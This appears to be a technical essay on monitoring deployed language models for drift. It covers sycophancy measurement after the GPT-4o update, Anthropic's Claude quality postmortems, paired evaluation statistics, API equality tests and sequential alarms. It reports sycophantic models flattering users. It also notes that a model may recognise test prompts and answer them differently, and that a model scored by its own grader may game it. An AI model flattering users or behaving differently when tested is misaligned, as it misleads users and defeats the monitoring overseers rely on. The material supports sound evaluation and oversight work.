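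Measuring the fault directly takes far less data. If the share of sycophantic answers rises from 10% to 20%, reliable graders need about 200 answers from each version to detect the increase. The Weather Channel's audience created a similar problem by preferring forecasts that overstated the chance of rain, but a rain gauge could show that error.

Experiments suggest that people prefer flattery even when it affects them badly. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) summarises a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford. Among 2,405 participants, those who talked to a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

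The researchers needed a standard other than the user's opinion, so they used about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each story, most commenters thought the writer was at fault. The 11 models they tested sided with the writer 51% of the time. An operator could test every new version on such stories, and would need about 470 of them to detect a rise from 51% to 60%. Reddit's majority is sometimes wrong, but that matters less when comparing two versions on the same stories.

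Lambert also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who argues that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A different judge would have no stake in the user being right, but may still prefer a pleasant answer.

### What OpenAI changed and measured afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, consider adding a trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates.

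Giving testers' impressions more weight would also mean acting on more false alarms. If one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones, then only about 31% of the updates that worry them are bad. Blocking all of them would hold back many good updates, so it would be better to treat unease as a reason to find out what feels wrong and measure it. Such a check takes little effort with 200 graded answers per version.

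OpenAI published its first comparison of its models' sycophancy in the *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). On prepared conversations, where lower scores mean less sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with the main GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The live-traffic figures come from a random sample of answers, so they don't depend on which users chose to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

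However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the same grader produced the published results, GPT-5 may partly have been trained to give answers that this grader scored well, just as the updated GPT-4o had been trained to give answers that users liked. Ruling this out would require independent graders or human readers.

User approval continued to influence the product. After complaints that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI made it warmer with touches such as "Good question". In a message quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the company said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Small tests could have missed one. If 5% of answers had been sycophantic before, detecting a rise to 6% would have taken about 8,100 answers from each version. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It was still the company's highest-scoring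 model for sycophancy, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026).

Evidence is mixed on whether sycophancy is increasing across models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model tested gave more reasons for users' views than against them. This imbalance had grown only slightly since 2024, and the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes Stanford research in which almost half of the known weaknesses studied had disappeared, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown worse.

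Deciding what to count is part of the difficulty. SYCON Bench, a benchmark, has a simulated user push back for several rounds and records whether the model changes its position. When *FIGS* (2026) applied this measure to a set of its own scenarios, 14 of the 25 changes of position were correct responses to what the user had said. An operator could improve a model's score by training it to change its position less often, but this might only make the model keep positions it should change.

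## Small falls in the quality of Claude

A small fall in overall quality is harder for graders to look for than a fault someone has already named, such as flattery, because it only makes ordinary mistakes a little more common. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two such falls, one in 2025 and one in 2026. Both lasted for weeks. The company's tests missed them, and users' complaints led to their discovery.

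### Misrouted requests in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the company's infrastructure. On 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going by mistake to servers meant for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens at once. These servers gave worse answers to ordinary requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent many more requests to them, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

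The extent of the misrouting depended on how people accessed the model. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, the coding assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%.

The other two faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. A reader could see this fault in a single output, and Anthropic now checks for unexpected characters when it deploys new code. The other fault came from the compiler that translates the model's code for Google's chips, and sometimes caused the most probable next token to be discarded. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

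Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed the decline. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still pass a test after making one. The company had also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), commenter Mike Hearn objected that the company planned more evaluations but seemed to have no automated test for the compiler fault. Such a test doesn't need a large sample when the correct result is known exactly.

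### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In the second episode, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March 2026, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown that medium effort slightly reduced quality and greatly shortened waits. Users preferred the higher quality, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

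On 26 March, the company introduced a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude kept losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

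The third change, made on 16 April, was the instruction to be less wordy, which had passed weeks of testing. It limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation then showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

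Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's executives at first attributed the complaints to intended changes in speed and token use, which the company had announced in its changelog. This explanation was plausible for the first change, but it didn't explain the forgetfulness.

### Why users noticed first

Users try every feature on real work, and a user who encounters a fault may encounter it many times. In 2025, for example, a conversation that had once reached the wrong server usually stayed there.

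Suppose a service succeeds on 80% of requests on its healthy servers but only 60% on its faulty ones. Someone who makes 20 requests a day should expect four failures on a healthy server and eight on a faulty one. On a given day, about 3% of users on healthy servers and 58% of users on faulty ones have eight or more failures. If 1,000 of 100,000 users are stuck on faulty servers, the number with at least eight failures that day rises from about 3,200 to 3,760, although the overall success rate falls by only 0.2 percentage points.

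However, about 85% of those 3,760 users were merely unlucky. Their complaints would look the same as the others, which fits Anthropic's statement in both accounts that it could not at first tell the reports from normal variation. Detailed complaints helped more. In 2026 the company credited users who had submitted feedback through the product or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. In its earlier incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), it thanked users for "detailed community reports".

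Complaints can also rise when nothing is wrong. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. They used 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the total, and their share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. In 2024, the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of the votes that named a winner.

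If an operator receives 10,000 ratings a month and the share of bad ones rises from 17.1% to 18.8%, the rise is three standard errors from zero, but it could come from users' rising standards rather than a fault in the model. An old, unchanged model can reveal such a shift, just as fixed answers reveal a changed grader. If users rate both models without knowing which is which, the operator can subtract the change in the old model's ratings from the change in the current model's. When Chen and colleagues estimated each month's harshness from other models, the average trend for a given model shrank from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Standards that rise by 1.71 points a month add less than 0.06 points a day, so they can't explain a sudden jump.

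### Comparing two versions

The formula for one stated probability compares a success rate with a fixed number. When an operator compares two versions, both rates are estimates, and both add noise. If each version gets its own random sample of tasks, a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power require

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

tasks per version, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. For a fall from 80% to 77%, this is 7.84 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.0009, or about 2,900.

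Much of the noise comes from the tasks, because one version may happen to get easier ones. Giving both versions the same tasks removes this source. Suppose the new version fails on 6.5% of tasks that the old one solved, and solves 3.5% that the old one failed. The results differ on 10% of tasks, and the net fall is three points. If d is the share of tasks with different results and δ is the net fall, the number of tasks needed is

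n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

which gives about 860. Among 860 tasks, the new version would lose about 56 and gain about 30. If the versions were equally good, each of those 86 tasks would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.7% of the time.

| Fall in success rate | Different tasks, per version | Same tasks, results differing on 10% |
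|---|---|---|
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 310 |
| 80% to 77% | 2,900 | 860 |
| 80% to 79% | 25,600 | 7,800 |

The saving depends on how similar the versions' results are. In the 77% example, versions with unrelated results would differ on about 34% of tasks, and using the same tasks for both would save nothing. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated the saving for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard. The paired test needed fewer questions for every pair, by a factor of 1.3 to 5.4 (median 2.15).

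Many results can change without a model becoming less accurate, so the share that changed does not measure decline. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice on the same hardware, 1.3% of about 25,000 results changed. One version that stored its numbers less precisely changed 8.7% of results with no loss of accuracy, while another changed 9.0% and lost 0.8 points of accuracy. The test must therefore check whether losses outnumber gains.

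Even with pairing, very small falls are hard to detect reliably. Kübler and colleagues detected a 0.3-point drop using about 20,000 questions, with 4.2% of results changing, but a test of that size would miss a true drop of 0.3 points about a third of the time. They also found a way to use fewer questions in repeated tests. They ran a model ten times with some randomness on 12,032 questions and set aside those it always got right or always got wrong. This removed more than 40% of the questions but kept 86% to 89% of the results that changed in two less precise versions of the model.

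Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks its evaluations contained. Suppose an evaluation has 500 tasks and the prompt line changes the result on 10% of them. The evaluation would detect a true three-point fall only 56% of the time if both prompts were tried on the same tasks, and 21% if they were tried on different tasks. Weeks of small evaluations that find no fall are therefore weak evidence that a change is harmless.

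A broader search also produces more false leads. If the line had no effect and the company ran 20 such evaluations, there would be about a 29% chance that at least one showed a drop of three points or more. The chance that at least one showed such a drop for both models would be about 0.6%, assuming the results are independent. The agreement between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 is therefore better evidence than the size of the drop.

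### How healthy traffic dilutes a fault

These calculations assume that a change affects every task. The routing fault affected a small part of the traffic, so the unaffected requests diluted its effect on the average.

Suppose again that the fault cuts success from 80% to 60% on the requests it reaches. The table uses the formula for two separate samples, because an operator watching live traffic sees different requests before and after the fault begins:

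| Share of requests affected | Overall success rate | Requests to grade per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% (the peak on Bedrock) | 79.96% | about 19 million |
| 0.8% (Sonnet 4 at first) | 79.84% | nearly 1 million |
| 16% (Sonnet 4 in the worst hour) | 76.8% | about 2,600 |
| 100% | 60% | about 80 |

Halving the affected share quadruples the sample needed.

The last row also applies to a slice of traffic. An operator who compares affected requests directly with the rest needs about 80 of each. If 0.8% of traffic is affected, 10,000 requests must arrive to include 80 affected ones, but a grader has to read only 160. To make this comparison, the operator has to record which server handled each request.

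As a remedy, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. This is necessary because a test on separate, correctly configured servers can't detect a routing fault. But these evaluations would also dilute the fault, since most test tasks would go to the right servers. If 0.8% of 3,000 tasks went to the wrong servers, 24 tasks would be affected, and the fault would cause about five extra failures. The evaluation would have to report results by server to catch the fault at that stage.

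An operator who doesn't know where the fault is can test each group of servers separately. Suppose there are 125 equal groups and one is faulty, which again affects 0.8% of requests. With a threshold strict enough for 125 tests, as in the search for goblins, about 84 graded answers from each group would be enough to find it. That is 10,500 graded answers in total, compared with nearly two million if the operator only compared the average grade before and after the fault began.

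The slices have to match the fault, though. In 2025 the problem arose when ordinary requests reached servers meant for very long ones. If half the requests in a slice are unaffected, its success rate falls by only ten percentage points, and the operator needs about 290 graded requests from the slice and 290 from elsewhere to detect the drop. The 2026 fault, which deleted reasoning, would have stood out only in a slice of sessions that had once been idle for more than an hour. An operator is unlikely to set up that slice in advance, but complaints about forgetfulness after a break could suggest it.

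Slices also differ for harmless reasons. People who send very long documents may ask harder questions, so a low success rate on the servers that handle them doesn't necessarily mean those servers are faulty. To check, an operator can compare the slice's success rate with its past rate, or combine slicing with pairing by sending the same tasks to both groups of servers. As with the goblin count, the graded requests should come from different conversations.

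### ChatGPT's changes in 2023

Customers can't see which server handled their requests, or whether the company has changed the model. In an early attempt to measure such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large differences on several tasks.

One task was to say whether a number was prime, and critics objected that the test contained only primes. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100%, and one that always answers "not prime" would score 0%. Neither can recognise primes, and both would score 50% if half the numbers were composite. A collapse in the score could therefore mean that the model had switched from one default answer to the other. This would still be drift, and could break software that relied on the old answers, but it would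 not show that the model had become worse at mathematics.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports rates of 2.8% and 7.0% for how often a version changed its answer when asked again. It notes that none of the drift studies it reviews states the smallest change its method could detect, so a finding of "no change" from such a study would be hard to interpret.

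### Testing whether an API serves the same model

An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's servers. A provider may alter the model to save money, for example by storing its numbers less precisely. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for such changes that needs no answer key:

1. Collect about ten responses to each of 25 prompts from a trusted copy of the model, and the same number from the API.
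2. For every two responses to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same character. "The cat sat" and "the cat ran" match at 9 of 11 positions, ignoring capitals.
3. Calculate the average match within the trusted set, within the API's set, and between the two sets.
4. Add the two averages within sets and subtract twice the average between them. For identical models, the result should be close to zero.
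5. Shuffle the responses between the two sets many times and repeat the calculation. Report a difference if the real result exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

This is a two-sample test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. It can also check for drift if an earlier set of responses from the same API replaces the trusted copy. In simulations that compared tokens instead of characters, its median power against altered models was 77.4%.

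In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each of which was one company's service for one of Meta's four Llama models under study. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. At the stricter 1% false alarm rate they used here, chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The team disclosed this connection and did not share the work with any provider before publication.

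A difference does not necessarily mean that quality has declined. On programming tasks, the measured distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which describes a related test, does not treat a deviation as proof of fraud and lists harmless causes such as updated weights and stored responses.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that repeatedly requests a single token and compares the average log probabilities that the API reports. The test could detect a single step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It doesn't work where companies withhold those probabilities.

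Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* by using prompts for which two candidates for the first token are almost tied. Even at the lowest randomness setting, the model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other, and a tiny change to the model can break the tie. The researchers sampled up to five such prompts 50 times each at the start, then three times a day. If a tie is even, three samples from one prompt will agree by chance a quarter of the time, but the samples will agree on all five prompts at once only about once in a thousand checks.

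They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days, to guard against false alarms from repeated testing. Eight endpoints changed. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year. In a wider search of 131 endpoints, the method found at least one suitable prompt for only 78% of them.

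Other researchers have applied Gao and colleagues' test to "shadow" APIs, which resell access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that responses from one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed statistically from OpenAI's. It warns that passing the test covers only the prompts used and doesn't prove that the reseller is honest. A dishonest provider could also spot unusual test prompts and send them to the real model, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic. The model may also recognise fixed test prompts and answer them differently from other requests.

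These tests would probably not have found the Claude faults much sooner. At the original rate of 0.8%, a test with 250 API requests would have included about two misrouted ones. The three changes in 2026 did not affect the API, because they were all in Claude Code and related products. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a similar case with xAI's Grok 4. In October 2025, the model's scores for endorsing a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science averaged 33 on the website and ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75, although the company had documented no change. The average score through the API was 24.8 both times. A customer who relies on a finished product therefore has to test that product, with the same settings and long sessions its users have.

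## Alarms for a stream that is checked every day

After the misrouting faults of 2025, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. Most of the tests described so far don't suit continuous use, because they assume the operator chooses the sample size in advance and looks at the result once.

Suppose an operator grades a new batch of answers every day and tests each batch at a 5% false alarm rate. If nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm in n days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 51% after 14 days, 79% after 30 and 99% after 90. Over a year the operator should expect about 18 false alarms.

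Testing all the answers collected so far, instead of only the latest batch, makes the chance of a false alarm grow more slowly but doesn't stop it from growing. With equal batches, the chance is about 19% after ten tests and 37% after a hundred, and it keeps rising towards 100%. This happens because the gap between the observed and expected share of right answers, measured in standard errors, fluctuates and eventually crosses any fixed limit.

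The operator could keep the chance of any false alarm in a year near 5% by lowering the false alarm rate of each daily test to about 0.014%. Detecting that "80% sure" answers are right only 70% of the time would then take about 360 such answers in a single day, compared with 137 for a test run only once. The daily tests also ignore evidence from earlier days, so a fault that looks slightly suspicious every day for a month might never set off an alarm. Cumulative sum charts and e-processes avoid this problem by accumulating evidence as it arrives.

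### The cumulative sum chart

The statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart in 1954, and factories have long used it to catch small, lasting changes in production. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), Franck, Driscoll and colleagues adapted it to monitor calibration.

The operator first chooses a fault to look for, such as "80% sure" answers that are right only 70% of the time. Each answer then gets a score w, the logarithm of how much more probable the result is under the fault than under an accurate label:

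- right answer: w = ln(0.7 / 0.8) = −0.134
- wrong answer: w = ln(0.3 / 0.2) = +0.405

The chart adds up the scores but never lets the sum S fall below zero:

new S = max(0, old S + w)

If the label is accurate, the scores average −0.026, so the sum stays near zero most of the time. If only 70% of answers are right, the scores average +0.028 and the sum climbs. Without the floor at zero, a long good period would build up a large negative sum, which the scores after a new fault would have to cancel before the alarm could go off.

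The operator raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. The averages below are approximate and apply to this illustration:

| Threshold | Answers until a false alarm, if 80% are right | Answers until detection, if 70% are right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 800 | 80 |
| 4 | 2,400 | 115 |
| 5 | 7,000 | 150 |

Raising the threshold by one makes false alarms almost three times rarer and delays detection by only about 35 answers. However, a chart that runs for long enough will eventually give a false alarm at any threshold.

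Franck and colleagues' version can combine forecasts with different stated probabilities. They describe a fault as a change in the odds. If the true odds are half the stated odds, for example, a stated 80% (4 to 1) means 67% (2 to 1), and a stated 50% means 33%. The threshold also adjusts to the forecasts. At each step, the researchers simulated 5,000 outcomes as if the forecasts were accurate, and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of the simulated sums exceeded it. They then dropped the sums above the threshold, which kept the risk of a false alarm the same at every step.

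The researchers tested the chart with a false-alarm risk of 0.5% per step, which should give a false alarm every 200 steps on average. With calibrated forecasts, the average was between 205 and 234 steps. They then doubled or halved the true odds, or made the true probabilities more or less extreme than the stated ones. The chart detected these faults after an average of 28 to 43 steps with one forecast per step, and 14 to 23 steps with about four forecasts per step. These faults were large, and each chart was set up to look for the fault they had introduced. An operator who sets the chart up for the wrong fault should expect longer delays.

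In a more realistic test, Franck and colleagues trained an image classifier to estimate the probability that a picture showed a vehicle rather than an animal, but left planes and birds out of the training pictures. They then monitored it on 8,000 pictures of familiar kinds, followed by 2,000 of planes and birds. The chart gave no alarm during the first 8,000 pictures and gave one 47 pictures after the change. In practice, unfamiliar objects would probably appear a few at a time, so detection would take longer.

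Four charts monitored this stream, each designed to detect a different fault, and two never detected the change. An operator who doesn't know which fault to expect should therefore run several charts, with a stricter threshold on each to limit false alarms.

### A running bet against calibration

An e-process limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm, no matter how long the monitoring lasts or how often the operator checks. It works like a series of bets against the system's stated confidence.

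The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that "80% sure" answers are right only 70% of the time. Each right answer multiplies the stake by 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. If the label is accurate, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1

The operator raises an alarm if the stake ever reaches 20. If the label is accurate, this happens at most 5% of the time. A gambler who starts with 1, plays a fair game and stops on reaching 20 can't finish with more than 1 on average. If the chance of reaching 20 were above 5%, the average would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1.

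| Answers | Right | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 7 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 70 | 17 |
| 110 | 77 | 22 |

If 70% of answers are actually correct, the logarithm of the stake grows by an average of 0.0282 per answer, so the stake takes roughly ln(20) / 0.0282, or 106, answers to reach 20. The number varies a lot between runs, and the operator needs about 160 answers for an 80% chance of having raised the alarm. A test run once, and only for overconfidence, would need about 109 for the same chance. The additional answers are needed because the operator can check at any time.

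The choice of bet also matters. The same bet on 70% reaches 20 after about 37 answers if 60% of answers are right, but it takes about 2,500 answers if 75% are right. In the latter case, a bet on 75% would take only about 400. If the system is underconfident and 90% of its answers are right, a bet on 70% loses money.

The operator can split the stake to cover several possibilities. For example, the operator could bet half on a true rate of 70% and half on 90%, and raise an alarm when the total reaches 20. Either half then has to grow 40-fold instead of 20-fold to trigger the alarm on its own, so detecting a true rate of 70% takes about 131 answers instead of 106. If the operator splits the stake equally over 20 slices of the traffic, the share on any one slice has to grow 400-fold, which takes about 213 answers from that slice. The chance of ever giving a false alarm in any slice stays below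 5%.

The e-process and the cumulative sum chart use the same evidence, since the chart's scores are the logarithms of the bet's multipliers. A threshold of 3 on the chart therefore corresponds to a stake of about 20. Unlike the e-process, the chart resets the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This lets the chart raise an alarm after 80 answers instead of 106, but it also gives a false alarm about every 800 answers.

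The floor matters most when a fault begins late. Suppose the label is accurate for 1,000 answers and then the true rate falls to 70%. By the time the rate falls, the stake has typically shrunk to less than a hundred-billionth of its original size, and it takes about another 1,000 answers to reach 20. The chart still needs only about 80 answers to raise an alarm. A simple e-process therefore suits an operator checking whether a newly released system is calibrated, while a chart suits one who is monitoring a working system for new faults and can investigate an occasional false alarm.

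### Sequential tests of weather forecasts

Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, were among the first to apply e-values, the building blocks of an e-process, to probability forecasts. Their method tests whether one forecaster scores better than another by more than luck would explain, and the analyst doesn't have to fix the number of forecasts in advance. A forecaster can score better through better calibration or through forecasts closer to 0% or 100%, so the result doesn't show whether either forecaster is calibrated.

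Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel then tested calibration itself in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021), using forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and precipitation for 22 German weather stations. They took forecasts for one to three days ahead from ECMWF's ensemble, applied statistical corrections fitted to data up to 2008, and tested the corrected forecasts on data from 2009 to March 2014.

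These forecasts assign a probability to each part of a range of possible outcomes, such as temperatures. To check them, Arnold and colleagues recorded where in the forecast range each outcome fell. If a forecast gave a 30% chance of a temperature below the one that occurred, the outcome was at the 30th percentile. If the forecasts are calibrated, outcomes fall equally often at every percentile, so a histogram of the percentiles is flat. The histogram slopes if the forecasts are biased and is high at both ends if they are too narrow.

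The researchers used the first year of test data to estimate where outcomes tended to fall, bet that later outcomes would fall in the same places, and updated the bet as they went along. This meant they didn't have to choose a fault in advance, and the stake grew only when the forecasts kept making the same kind of error.

Their test of one-day wind forecasts at Schwerin shows why it helps to check the stake throughout the period. By the end of 2011, the stake had passed 10 million. The chance of this ever happening with calibrated forecasts is at most one in 10 million. But the final stake was close to zero and the histogram for the whole period was nearly flat, so an analyst who looked only at the end would have concluded that the forecasts were calibrated. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the bias changed direction at the end of 2011, so the two errors nearly cancelled in the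 histogram. The bet had adapted to the old bias and lost money on the new one, so a shrinking stake doesn't show that a forecaster has become calibrated.

On the island of Helgoland, the stake against one-day temperature forecasts usually grew in the first half of each year but not the second. Temperatures were higher than forecast from January to June, while the forecasts for July to December were fairly well calibrated. The correction method used separate settings for April to September and October to March, so it divided the year in the wrong places. A single test on several years of data would have detected the bias without showing when in the year it occurred.

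The uncorrected ensemble forecasts failed very quickly. At Helgoland, the stake against the one-day forecasts passed 100 million within 37 days of betting for each of the three kinds of weather.

Longer lead times weaken the test. Because successive three-day forecasts overlap, the researchers could not multiply all the results together. They ran three bets, each using every third day, and averaged the stakes. An operator faces the same problem when a system's answers take weeks to verify.

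### PITMonitor

Arnold and colleagues test whether forecasts are calibrated. An operator may instead want to know whether calibration has changed, for example because the system was slightly overconfident from the start and the operator has already allowed for it. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, describes PITMonitor, which gives an alarm only for changes. The name refers to the probability integral transform, the technical term for an outcome's percentile in the forecast range. It works as follows:

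1. Calculate the percentile of each new outcome.
2. Rank it among all the percentiles so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, even if the forecasts were never calibrated.
3. Bet that the new rank will fall where earlier ranks have been most common, and multiply the stake accordingly.
4. Start a fresh bet at every outcome, because the change could begin at any time. The bet that starts at outcome t gets a share 1 / (t(t + 1)) of the original stake, and these shares add up to 1.
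5. Raise an alarm when the bets are worth 20 in total, which keeps the chance of ever giving a false alarm below 5%.

The fresh bets reduce the problem of late faults but don't remove it. In the earlier illustration, a bet that starts at answer 1,001 gets about a millionth of the original stake, so it has to grow about 20-million-fold to raise an alarm. At a true rate of 70%, this takes about 600 answers, compared with about 1,000 for the original bet and 80 for the chart.

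Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 stable cases followed by 2,500 affected by a change. A neural network, well calibrated at the start, made the forecasts. Farran compared the results with seven existing drift detectors at their default settings. The best of these was ADWIN, which compares recent data with older data and adjusts how far back it looks:

| Type of change | PITMonitor's average delay | ADWIN's average delay |
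|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all cases | 77 cases | 27 cases |
| Gradual, affecting all cases | 189 cases | 27 cases |
| Local, spreading in three steps | 1,919 cases | 115 cases |

PITMonitor gave a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in the other 96.2%, so it detected every change that began while it was still running. ADWIN did better on both counts in this benchmark, with 0.9% false alarms and 99.1% detected. However, ADWIN has no guarantee for a stream of unlimited length, and its false alarm rate could be higher over a longer stable period.

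Four of the other detectors gave false alarms in about 90% or more of the streams. One of them, a form of the cumulative sum chart called Page-Hinkley, did so in 99.6%. This is a good reason to set the threshold by simulation, as Franck and colleagues did, rather than accept a default.

PITMonitor detects local changes slowly. On average, it raised the alarm after more than three quarters of the affected cases had passed. This delay is a serious weakness for monitoring AI systems, because their faults often begin in one slice of the traffic. Running a separate monitor on each slice would help if the slices matched the affected cases.

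PITMonitor also estimates when the change began. For changes that affected all cases, the estimate was off by an average of 1.2 cases when the change was sudden and 6.8 when it was gradual. For local changes, the average error was 1,839 cases, because the method tends to pick the largest step rather than the first. An estimate accurate to within a few cases could help an operator find the update or configuration change responsible.

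PITMonitor becomes less sensitive after a long stable period, and the evidence of a change fades as new cases join the record against which later ones are ranked. Its alarms also don't distinguish an improvement from a decline, so fixing an overconfident model is likely to trigger one. The operator has to check the histogram to see which kind of change occurred.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

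An alarm shows that the results no longer match what the operator expected, but the cause could be the model, its users or the grader.

Suppose a model labels all its answers "80% sure". It gets 90% of easy questions right and 60% of hard ones, and a third of its questions are hard, so it is right 80% of the time overall. If the share of hard questions rises to two thirds, only 70% of its answers will be right, and a bet on 70% that starts at 1 will reach 20 after roughly 106 answers. The label is now too high for the people using the model, but the model itself hasn't changed, so restoring an older version would not help.

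A grader's errors can cause a false alarm. If "80% sure" answers are right 80% of the time, the earlier grader, which passes 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, will pass only 78% of these answers. The bet on 70% is then no longer fair, and the chance of a false alarm rises from under 5% to about 17%. If an update makes the grader pass only 93% of right answers, the chance is almost 50%. The operator can correct for known grader errors by betting against 78% instead of 80%, but this correction becomes wrong when the grader changes.

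Two comparisons can separate these causes. The operator can give the old and new versions of the model the same prompts and have the same grader mark both sets of answers. The operator can also have the current grader mark old answers again, as in the earlier section on graders:

| What changed | Old and new model on the same prompts | Current grader on old answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model | scores differ | marks stay the same |
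| The grader | scores stay the same | marks differ |
| The users | scores stay the same | marks stay the same |

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, used an e-process to compare two versions of a model. Their test sends each prompt to both versions, and a fixed scoring program rates both responses, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier prompts how the two sets of scores differ and uses this to place the next bet. If the model hasn't changed, the stake isn't expected to grow. The operator can also set a tolerance, so that the stake grows only if the difference exceeds it.

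The researchers removed the safety training from three small open models, saving ten altered versions of each. For the Llama model, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%. The test requires the old version or its stored responses, and it can miss a change that affects only questions outside the prompt set.

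Franck and colleagues advise operators to find out why calibration was lost before adjusting the stated probabilities in response to an alarm. They suggest checking whether someone updated the model without recalibrating it, whether conditions such as the season have changed, and whether new kinds of cases have appeared.

### Treating a language model as a process

Xie argues that operators should monitor a deployed language model much as a factory monitors production. Xie reports no experiments but describes what such monitoring would need.

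The operator would record whole interactions, including the context, the response, and any later feedback from users or software tools. They would score each interaction for the property of interest, such as whether the answer was right or whether a person had to correct it. They would estimate how the scores vary in normal operation and choose an alarm rule that detects lasting departures from that pattern. An alarm should lead to a definite action, such as recalibration, human review, or switching off one feature. Any earlier guarantee about the system's calibration may also be invalid until the operator has rechecked it under the new conditions.

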